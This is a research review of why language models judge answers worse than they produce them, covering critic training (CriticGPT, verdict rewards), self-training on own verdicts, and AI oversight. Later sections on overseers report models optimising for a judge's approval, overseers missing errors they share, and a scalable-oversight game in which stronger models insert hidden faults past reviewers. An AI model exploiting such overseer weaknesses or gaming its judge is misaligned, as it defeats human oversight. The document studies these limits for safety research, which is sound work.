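The main gap is between stating a rule and applying it, rather than between generating and judging. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme but writes lines that don't rhyme, then correctly judges that they don't.

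The surface account can explain why models define concepts easily, since many texts repeat the definitions. It doesn't easily explain how the models classified about 73% of the examples correctly, because some of the literary examples were poems published after the models' training data ended. If the only problem were that models seldom have to judge examples during training, they should have generated and edited examples much more reliably than they did.

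DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest being cautious about using self-consistency to measure judgement. The model hardly ever contradicted itself about examples it had generated, yet it misclassified about 24% of the examples it was given. Its own examples may have been easier to judge, or it may have consistently applied a slightly wrong idea of the concept.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the keystone assumption doesn't hold for people, because students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct classifications as well as the definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if a model answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would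 get all ten right only 35% of the time.

The assumption that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes is plausible for rhymes but less so for some of the other tasks. One was to construct a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse) and no repeated payoffs. Another was to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, where the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Each model also wrote only one example per concept, so its generation score is based on at most 32 responses.

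A second, automated test had models write new questions, produce a correct and a slightly incorrect answer to each, and grade the answers. The average failure rate was 0.62, or 31% before rescaling. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, because a model may also approve a wrong answer that it meant to be right. The results hardly agree with those of their other self-consistency test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the automated test but nearly worst on the other, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went from worst to among the best. The two tests therefore can't both be good measures of the same general ability to judge one's own work.

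### Tests that could separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions about what should happen to verdicts when a test changes. None of their proponents set out the predictions in this form:

| Change to the test | Surface imitation | Knowledge unused in verdicts | Imitation of an inferred author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder wrong options | Accuracy falls to chance once superficial cues are equal | Accuracy falls, but stays above chance where the model can produce the right answer | Accuracy falls most when wrong options sound like a reliable author |
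| Unfamiliar material | Writing and judging both fail | Both succeed where learned rules apply, with judging behind | Judging depends on cues to who wrote the material |
| A different prompt | Changes are erratic | Prompts that call up the relevant knowledge help | Verdicts improve or worsen with the judge the prompt suggests |
| A little training in judging | Gains stay close to the training examples | Gains spread to other subjects | Gains or losses spread, depending on the judge the examples suggest |

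Researchers have most often tested the effect of harder options. GPT-4 became much worse at picking the right summary when it had written the wrong options itself. Surface imitation predicts a large drop in accuracy, but so does a preference for text that sounds like a reliable author. The reasoning models in *Chronologic* rejected their own wrong answers, which counts against the surface account for those models and that task.

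Othello-GPT succeeded on unfamiliar boards that could not occur in a real game, which contradicts, in one small domain, the idea that models only imitate the surface of text. GPT-4 was less accurate on ciphers when the answer was improbable text, but it still got some right. Both results concern producing answers. The best evidence about judging answers is that models learned to verify invented facts before they could recall them, although they could reject some of the false answers using what they already knew.

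Changing the prompt has had large effects, as with the Professor Smith prompt and the word "Wait", which led models to correct errors they had otherwise left alone. We would expect this if models often fail to use what they know. But these scores, too, were for final answers, so they don't show whether a prompt describing a strict examiner would make a model's verdicts more accurate or just harsher. Distinguishing the two would require a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers.

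Training experiments give mixed evidence. Tsui's small set of mostly non-mathematical examples improved self-correction in mathematics, which favours the view that models have knowledge they don't use. But when Wu and colleagues trained a model to catch inserted errors in Sudoku, it still missed most natural ones. That result fits better with the view that models imitate only the surface of text, unless natural errors are harder for a model to detect.

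## How much training in judgement does it take to close the gap?

If language models judge badly only because they seldom practise it in training, a modest amount of practice should quickly improve their judgement, even on subjects they haven't practised. If they lack the skill, practice should help slowly and mainly on material similar to what they practised on.

Training a model to judge answers on one task doesn't guarantee that it will judge better on other tasks, and better judgement on any task doesn't guarantee that it will generate better answers, so a study has to measure all three. If most of the answers in a test are wrong, a model's accuracy as a judge can also rise just because it rejects more answers.

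### Ways of training a judge

The simplest method is to have a model imitate critiques that people wrote. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors read model-written summaries and described their faults. In the paper's example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is actually a video game. The researchers then fine-tuned a single model to write summaries, say whether a summary had a fault, and describe it. They counted the loss only on the words that people had supplied, so a verdict made up a larger share of the loss than in pretraining, where hundreds of tokens of other text also count.

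A second method has the model reason before it gives a verdict. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but then, judging without this step, called "7+8=15" false, as Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They also asked Alpaca-30B to write right and wrong answers to sums and then judge them. Its immediate verdicts matched what it had been asked to write 53.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the prompt showed it how to write out the calculation first, the figure rose to 62.9% without further training. According to Chen and colleagues, developers first trained models to write such checks by supervised fine-tuning, then by direct preference optimisation, and more recently by reinforcement learning.

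Reinforcement learning, the third method, needs a way to reward good judgement. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human preferences to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Knowing about at least one real bug made the critiques easier to rank. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

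As is usual in preference training, this reward can favour a critique that convinces people but is false. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model for mathematical proofs, adds a check on its proof verifier to deal with this problem.

Developers can reward correct verdicts directly when a program can check the answers. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, a model answers mathematics problems and a program marks the answers. The model then judges a selection of these answers, half of them right and half wrong, and earns a reward whenever its verdict matches the program's mark. A model that approves every answer therefore earns only half of the rewards. The selection leaves out problems that the model never answered correctly.

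### Verdicts on the trained task

Saunders and colleagues found a way to compare writing, judging and critiquing on the same scale. They took two answers by a model to the same question and kept one of them, chosen in one of three ways:

| Ability | How one answer is kept | 
|---|---|
| Generating (G) | At random |
| Discriminating (D) | The model's own verdict decides |
| Critiquing (C) | The model critiques both, and people decide which critique reveals the less serious fault |

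If D gives better answers than G, the model can recognise its better work. If D also gives better answers than C, the model has some information about an answer's faults that it doesn't express in a critique.

D and C both beat G except where models couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, D also beat C by about the same amount at every model size, although the models had been trained to give both verdicts and critiques. On addition and on RACE, a reading comprehension test, C beat D. So the gap between D and C depends on the task, and there was no clear sign that larger models would close it.

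The researchers suggest that a model might recognise a particular contractor's style and associate it with more faults. The model could then judge a summary correctly without identifying any fault, which would explain why it can't put the fault into words. Relying on style would also make the trained judge less reliable on text in an unfamiliar style.

McAleese and colleagues estimate that, without critic training, a model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT at detecting bugs inserted into code. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that training aimed at judgement can take far less compute than making the model larger.

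CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. But ChatGPT, given only a prompt, had also caught more than the contractors. ChatGPT may therefore have had no evaluation deficit to close on this task, at least in finding bugs, though nobody checked whether the contractors could write code as well as ChatGPT.

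Avoiding false alarms was harder. Both models reported many more invented or trivial bugs than people did, although CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so counting only the bugs caught overstates how well a critic judges.

When Chen and colleagues trained models by directly rewarding correct verdicts, the larger models improved less. After 1,000 training steps, accuracy in judging another model's mathematics solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 59.8% to 65.7% for the one with three billion, and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the one with seven billion. The smallest model started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from correcting a bias or learning to state its verdicts properly. None of the three reached 70%, so they were still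 unreliable judges of schoolbook and competition mathematics after long direct training.

### Verdicts on other tasks

CriticGPT provides the most striking evidence of transfer. McAleese and colleagues applied it to replies in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecking the reply rated it substantially lower 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" replies.

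These two figures are imperfect measures of CriticGPT's skill. The 24% covers only replies in which it had reported a problem, and its critiques may have persuaded some of the contractors, who read them before deciding. The test shows that CriticGPT could find faults outside code, but it didn't include ChatGPT as a critic, and the original model might have found many of the same faults without practice on code.

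Training on inserted errors may also help a model catch natural ones. Most of the bugs CriticGPT trained on were inserted, yet when it was tested on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, CriticGPT caught more of them and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This is more encouraging than the Sudoku experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which a model that had learned to catch inserted errors missed most natural ones. The contractors who inserted CriticGPT's training bugs designed them to get past a critic, which probably made them better practice than random errors. But a person had already noticed each of the natural bugs in CriticGPT's test, so they were easier to catch than average.

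Li and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to similar tasks. After training Alpaca on 40 writing styles, such as "satirical" and "formal", they tested it on new ones, such as "humorous". Agreement between its writing and its verdicts rose from 65.9% to 87.1%, and agreement on a new set of quiz questions rose from 71.4% to 86.1%. These tests measured only agreement, however, so the model's verdicts could have matched its answers when both were wrong.

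In Chen and colleagues' study, models trained to judge finished answers were also better at recovering from mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the start of a solution. The skill therefore carried over to unfinished reasoning, but only within mathematics. A stronger test of the claim that models judge poorly only because they haven't been trained to would train them to judge answers in one subject and test their judgement in an unrelated one, using equal numbers of good and bad answers, but none of these studies did this.

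### Does learning to judge improve the answers?

Chen and colleagues found that training a model only on verdicts improved its answers about as much as training it on answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, training alternated between the two:

| Model size | Trained on answers | Trained on verdicts | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
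| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

For the smallest model, it was not hard for training on verdicts to match the usual training on answers. In a related test that took a majority vote over many answers, training on answers raised the model's score on one set of problems from 52.2% to 54.2%, and training on verdicts raised it to 55.2%. Results also varied between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Training on verdicts gave the largest model a higher score than training on answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (74.7% against 70.9%), but a lower score on a recent competition for strong school students (11.7% against 18.1%).

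A model trained to judge answers to mathematics problems may also get practice in solving them. If it checks an answer by solving the problem again, the reward encourages correct solving as well as correct judging. Training to judge and training to solve both base their rewards on the same known answers. The result therefore shows that training a model to judge is a good way to use those answers, but not that a separate skill of judgement improved its solutions.

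Training on verdicts did change how the models worked. The largest one used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained on answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better checking, with less effort spent on pointless checks. Another possibility is that rewarding answers encouraged longer reasoning, while rewarding verdicts gave the model no reason to lengthen its solutions.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from imitation. It trained models on GPT-4o's critiques of solutions that could contain mistakes. On six mathematics benchmarks, these models did 4 to 10% better than models trained to imitate correct solutions. They also matched a model trained by reinforcement learning with 140 times as much compute. But the benchmarks measured problem-solving, so the gains don't show that the models became better judges. A good critique often explains the correct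 step as well as the mistake, which gives the model more mathematics to learn from.

### When a model supplies its own verdicts

If a model already judges well enough, it should be able to improve without known answers. Li and colleagues had Alpaca answer questions and judge its answers, kept only the cases where answer and judgement agreed, fine-tuned it on those, and repeated the process. They varied what counted as agreement so that a model couldn't succeed by approving every answer.

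A model's agreement with its own answer can be evidence that the answer is right, even when the model is mediocre at both answering and judging. If 64% of its answers and 80% of its verdicts are right, close to Alpaca's average starting scores, and the mistakes are independent, 88% of the answers it accepts will be right (0.512/(0.512 + 0.072)). In practice the benefit is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it judges. On quiz questions, consistent answers were only 10 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones.

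The next table gives averages over six tasks, including arithmetic, quiz questions and changes of writing style:

| Round of training | Agreement | Verdicts correct | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.1% | 79.9% | 63.9% |
| First | 85.9% | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| Second | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 94.1% | 88.4% | 73.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement in verdicts came in the first round. After that, Alpaca became more consistent but hardly more accurate. On an arithmetic planning task, consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds, while accuracy fell from 63% to 48%.

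*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better models do when trained on verdicts from a program that knows the answers than when trained on their own verdicts. The models solved Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. To train on its own verdicts, a model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. It kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, then trained by direct preference optimisation to favour those it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a second version, it also criticised and revised its solutions before choosing.

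All of the models trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test included puzzles with up to eight:

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

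The figures for the Gemma models in the "own verdicts" column are the best of four settings, so they slightly overstate how well the method works. With revisions, the 12-billion-parameter model improved 87% as much as it did with known answers, and the 4-billion-parameter model 72% as much. Qwen improved only 16% as much, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can teach itself.

More rounds of training didn't remove the difference. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma reached 44.1% after three rounds on its own verdicts, and 52.6% when known answers replaced those verdicts in the third round. Adding harder puzzles in a second stage raised these scores to 44.8% and 53.3%, respectively.

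Qi and colleagues identify the rejection of correct solutions as an important bottleneck, because it leaves a model with too few good examples. They tested the verdicts of the two smaller Gemma models on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions:

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before training | 52% | 42% |
| 4 billion, after one round | 62% | 18% |
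| 1 billion, before training | 32% | 30% |
| 1 billion, after one round | 36% | 22% |

The smaller model rejected more right solutions, but it also accepted wrong ones almost as often as right ones. If each model built preference pairs at random from these solutions, then among pairs with one right and one wrong solution, the 4-billion-parameter model would favour the right one about 60% of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model about 52%. So the smaller model may have struggled because its verdicts contained almost no information, rather than because it was too strict. The test used only 50 solutions of each kind, which is too few to tell which matters more.

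Revision has a similar drawback. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, revising each solution once corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but introduced errors into 12 of the 59 right ones. The smallest model spoiled almost as many solutions as it corrected, particularly on harder puzzles, which explains why revising didn't help it.

The method also helped little outside the puzzles. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of reasoning questions, many without a checkable answer, its accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. The improvement tapered off beyond 20,000 preference pairs, and training on 40,000 lowered scores on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning, although the change of material could also be responsible.

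### Is the skill new or already present?

All of these studies used very little data compared with pretraining, but not compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For their main summarising task, Saunders and colleagues trained on about 6,200 examples of writing summaries and more than 88,000 examples of judging summaries or critiques. Even then, the models could detect more faults than they could explain. Chen and colleagues' 1,000 steps of verdict training involved 128,000 answers and about a million sampled verdicts. Tsui used far less data. Training on 5,306 examples of correction removed most of a model's blind spot, though it taught the model to recheck its own work rather than to judge other texts.

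Fast early gains followed by a plateau suggest that training first brings an existing ability into use. Alpaca's verdicts improved by seven percentage points in one round without any new information about which answers were right. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers a model generates. After three rounds of training on its own verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma solved 44.1% of the puzzles with a single attempt, up from 31.0%. But the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but had added few new ones. Repeating the comparison with training on known answers would show whether using the model's own verdicts caused this limit.

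Changing the prompt tests more directly for unused judgement, because it adds no training. Qi and colleagues tried four prompts that asked models to judge solutions to 60 puzzles. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, judged 68% to 90% of the solutions correctly, depending on the prompt, so it could clearly judge much better than its lowest scores indicated. The 4-billion-parameter model scored between 53% and 60%, so none of the four prompts made it a good judge.

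Training improved the smaller model's verdicts from 55% correct to 72% in the test with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. But that training rewarded good solutions and gave the model no practice in judging them, and the test puzzles came from the training set. The model may have become a better judge mainly because it had learned to solve those puzzles.

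## What do these explanations predict for future models as overseers?

Models' verdicts matter most where people can't check all of the work themselves. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture, five mathematicians the same day posted a version they had checked. In August the company published results on ten more problems, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that some people in the public discussion asked language models which side was right.

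How far anyone should trust such verdicts depends partly on why models judge badly. Each explanation implies a forecast about overseers:

| Explanation | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seldom asks for verdicts | Targeted training makes good overseers | Trained judges improve only on faults like those they practised on |
| Training rewards approval | Stronger models make errors that look better to a judge | A judge catches as large a share of a strong model's errors as of a weak one's |
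| Text with verdicts is scarce | Overseers become strong where answers can be checked and stay weak elsewhere | Overseers improve just as much on work that no test can check |
| Models only imitate | Larger models still miss unfamiliar faults | Larger models catch more faults in new material |

The approval forecast assumes that training removes the errors a judge notices and leaves the rest. The scarcity forecast is based on the fact that a program can produce unlimited verdicts on sums and code but none on essays or research plans. More than one explanation can be right, so support for one forecast doesn't refute the others.

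### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

*Hard2Verify* tests judgement on recent mathematics problems, most of which ask for an argument instead of a short final answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from olympiad-level competitions. The final set has 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree, spent over 500 hours marking and rechecking them. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even when its own reasoning was sound. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct.

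Twenty-nine models then judged the steps. These are the results for six of them:

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weak judges approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1's verdicts were still right about 63% of the time, because most of the steps were right.

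GPT-5 was better at noticing that a solution was flawed than at finding the flaw. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, which required rejecting only one step in each, but when asked for the first wrong step, it gave the right one for only 63% of them. Longer reasoning helped several judges, but a majority vote over many quick verdicts from a small model did not help, perhaps because each verdict used equally little reasoning.

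Size alone made little difference. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters caught 38%, 37% and 36% of the wrong steps. The imitation account predicts this, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5 caught nearly four in five errors in solutions that other models had just written. How well a model judges seems to depend more on how developers trained it and how well it solves such problems than on its size.

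The benchmark also included process reward models, which developers train to score the steps of a solution. The best known, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on an older and easier test of finding the first error, but 37.3 on the same task on this benchmark. This counts against the forecast that targeted training makes good overseers, although these models had a somewhat different target. They are trained to predict whether a step is likely to lead to the right final answer, and a step in a proof can do that without being justified.

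### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to catch?

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also judged one another's solutions and their own. All three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judge, accepted almost every solution and could not identify the two stronger models' errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. *Hard2Verify* connects this with other findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini did, yet it caught its own errors more often than Gemini's, so the best solver's errors were not the hardest for it to catch. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

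A comparison of three writers can't establish a trend, but *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models. They answered thousands of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and also judged answers. When the writer was stronger, judges caught a substantially smaller share of its errors and accepted slightly more of its right answers, so weak writers gained more from having their answers screened. When GPT-4o screened the answers of two Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the performance gap between them shrank by 76%.

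The approval account predicts that judges will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, but this could happen without any training on approval. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, and a judge catches only the obvious ones, which are 80% of the total. If the next version avoids 18 of the obvious errors but still makes the other 7, the judge catches 2 of 7, or 29%, even though no error has become more convincing.

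*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the stronger claim that a judge's ability to tell right from wrong can collapse when a model optimises for that judge's acceptance. It exempts judges such as formal proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs however the model produced them. Testing the claim would require comparing one model's errors before and after such training, using the same judge. Wen and colleagues made that comparison with human judges, but Chandna and colleagues dispute the result. Stronger models' errors seem harder to catch, but training for a judge's acceptance may not be the reason.

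### When the overseer shares the writer's errors

Suppose an overseer catches 90% of random errors, but only 50% of the errors it would make itself. If a share $s$ of another model's errors are ones the overseer would also make, it catches

$$c(s) = 0.9(1-s) + 0.5s = 0.9 - 0.4s$$

Suppose also that the other model is wrong 20% of the time, and that the overseer accepts 95% of right answers:

| Shared errors | Errors caught | Accepted answers that are wrong |
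|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 70% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 60% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 11.6% |

A more accurate writer doesn't necessarily leave fewer undetected errors. Suppose an overseer misses 50% of the errors it shares with the writer, meaning those it would also make itself, and 10% of the others. If the writer's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the proportion of its errors that are shared rises from 25% to 75%, the overseer misses four errors in every hundred answers both before and after.

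If an overseer misses 50% of shared errors, repeated checks help only if it doesn't miss the same ones each time. Five checks together miss only about 3% of these errors if each check has an independent, even chance of catching any one of them, but they still miss 50% if the overseer always misses the same half. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this difference and concludes that researchers should measure an overseer on real errors by the model it will judge.

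Real overseers show something like the pattern in the example. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had each model judge answers by all six. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Even after the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being easier to accept, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

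Having the model solve the problem again was a poor check. When it answered again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success when they made the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, look for only that detail, and base its verdict on what it found. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by an average of 14.6 percentage points compared with the best re-answering method.

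### How similar are different models' errors?

Using a different model as the overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but made their errors independently. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.42. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

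Nine judges then marked other models' free-form answers to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Controlling for accuracy weakened the relationship but did not eliminate it.

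Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They couldn't establish why, and their measure covers only multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same base design.

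Such similarity also matters when one model trains another. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models that had been trained on the task. The larger models improved more when they differed more from the smaller models, and on average they ended up more accurate than the smaller models.

More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

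$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

On this measure, the three frontier models together are worth fewer than 1.5 independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, gave ten judges worth about 3.5. But judges also need to be accurate. A vote among the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, and adding eight more judges, five of them weaker open models, lowered this to 91.5%.

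Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of the correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made real errors on 5% of the pairs, the judges' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation between the open judges' errors, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

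It isn't clear which stage of training makes models' errors similar. When the researchers fine-tuned three open models by reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This training was light, so the much longer training that frontier models receive could still have an effect. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models specialised for applying marking schemes, and both kinds made nearly all the same confident errors. Disagreement among the human markers and unstated marking conventions may account for some of these errors.

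### Better instructions or more training?

If models have judging ability that they rarely use, good instructions should bring out much of it without further training. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, using olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7%, while Qwen3.5-35B, a much smaller open model, reached 76.6%. The small models also changed their verdicts more often when asked again.

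Small models typically missed errors by repeating the faulty reasoning and accepting it, or by filling a gap in the proof themselves without noticing that the author had left it open. Naik and colleagues had another model search for instructions that would prevent this. One successful prompt told the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Across twelve prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B identified all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs (the paper gives the number it missed as both three and five). With any single prompt, it found at most 108.

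Finding each error with at least one of 12 prompts is much easier than giving one reliable verdict, and some of the prompts wrongly rejected over a third of the correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set of prompts and passed a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks accepted it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above that of the frontier models.

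This is good evidence that small models can judge proofs better than they usually do, which supports the forecast that practice in judging would help. It doesn't show how much training could improve them. CriticGPT and the models that Chen and colleagues trained improved at judging, but nobody has shown that such training makes a model a reliable judge across unrelated subjects. Instructions can also make a model a worse judge. When GPT-5.2 was told to check every step strictly, it rejected many correct proofs, and its balanced accuracy fell by 27 points as a result.

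### Work without an answer key

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that most open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement, with no single object that a computer could check. The benchmark uses formal proofs, which a computer can check, but the paper also describes a separate effort in which two or three experts from a pool of thirty refereed each of 39 proofs written in ordinary language. The scarcity forecast implies that models will be slow to replace such referees.

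GPT-5's results on *Hard2Verify* are evidence against a strict version of this forecast, since no program could check most of those solutions. Skill that a model gains from problems a program can check evidently carries over to proofs, where each step is still either justified or not.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that frontier models' advantage as judges is smaller on matters of opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the reference answers on 92% of general pairs of replies but only 71% of pairs about safety. The small open judges scored 66% and 65% on the same two sets, so the frontier models' lead shrank from 26 percentage points to 6. Part of the drop may reflect reasonable disagreement with the people who labelled the safety pairs. The case against the forecast would be stronger if future models caught up on such questions without additional human judgments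 to learn from.

Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) asked Gemini 3.7 Flash and a GPT model to do this for 225 suspicious statements. The models gave the same verdict on 90.7% of them, and both called 17 statements faithful. The paper then told the models that each of these 17 problems should have one answer but Lean had accepted two, and asked why they considered the statement faithful. Both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The follow-up message contained real evidence, so the new verdicts may well have been better, but it also made clear which verdict the questioner expected.

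### How oversight changes with the difference in skill

Overseers may have to judge models more capable than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and a stronger opponent, using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ in a game and its opponent has $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

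$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Engels and colleagues measured how each model's rating in a game rose with its general rating, taken from a public chatbot leaderboard. An overseer whose game rating is 400 points below its opponent's wins one game in eleven. In a debate game, where a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading the judge. In code review, by contrast, writers gained more from general ability than reviewers did.

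The researchers used these trends to estimate how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general rating. They allowed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Even with the best number of links, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The estimates extend straight lines fitted to older models, and in two of the games the overseer needs social or strategic skill as well as judgement.

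The code-review game provides some evidence against the approval forecast. Its writers had to insert a hidden fault into a working program, and stronger models did better mainly because their altered programs more often worked as intended. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it. However, the faults were often obvious to people, and none of the writers had trained against these reviewers.
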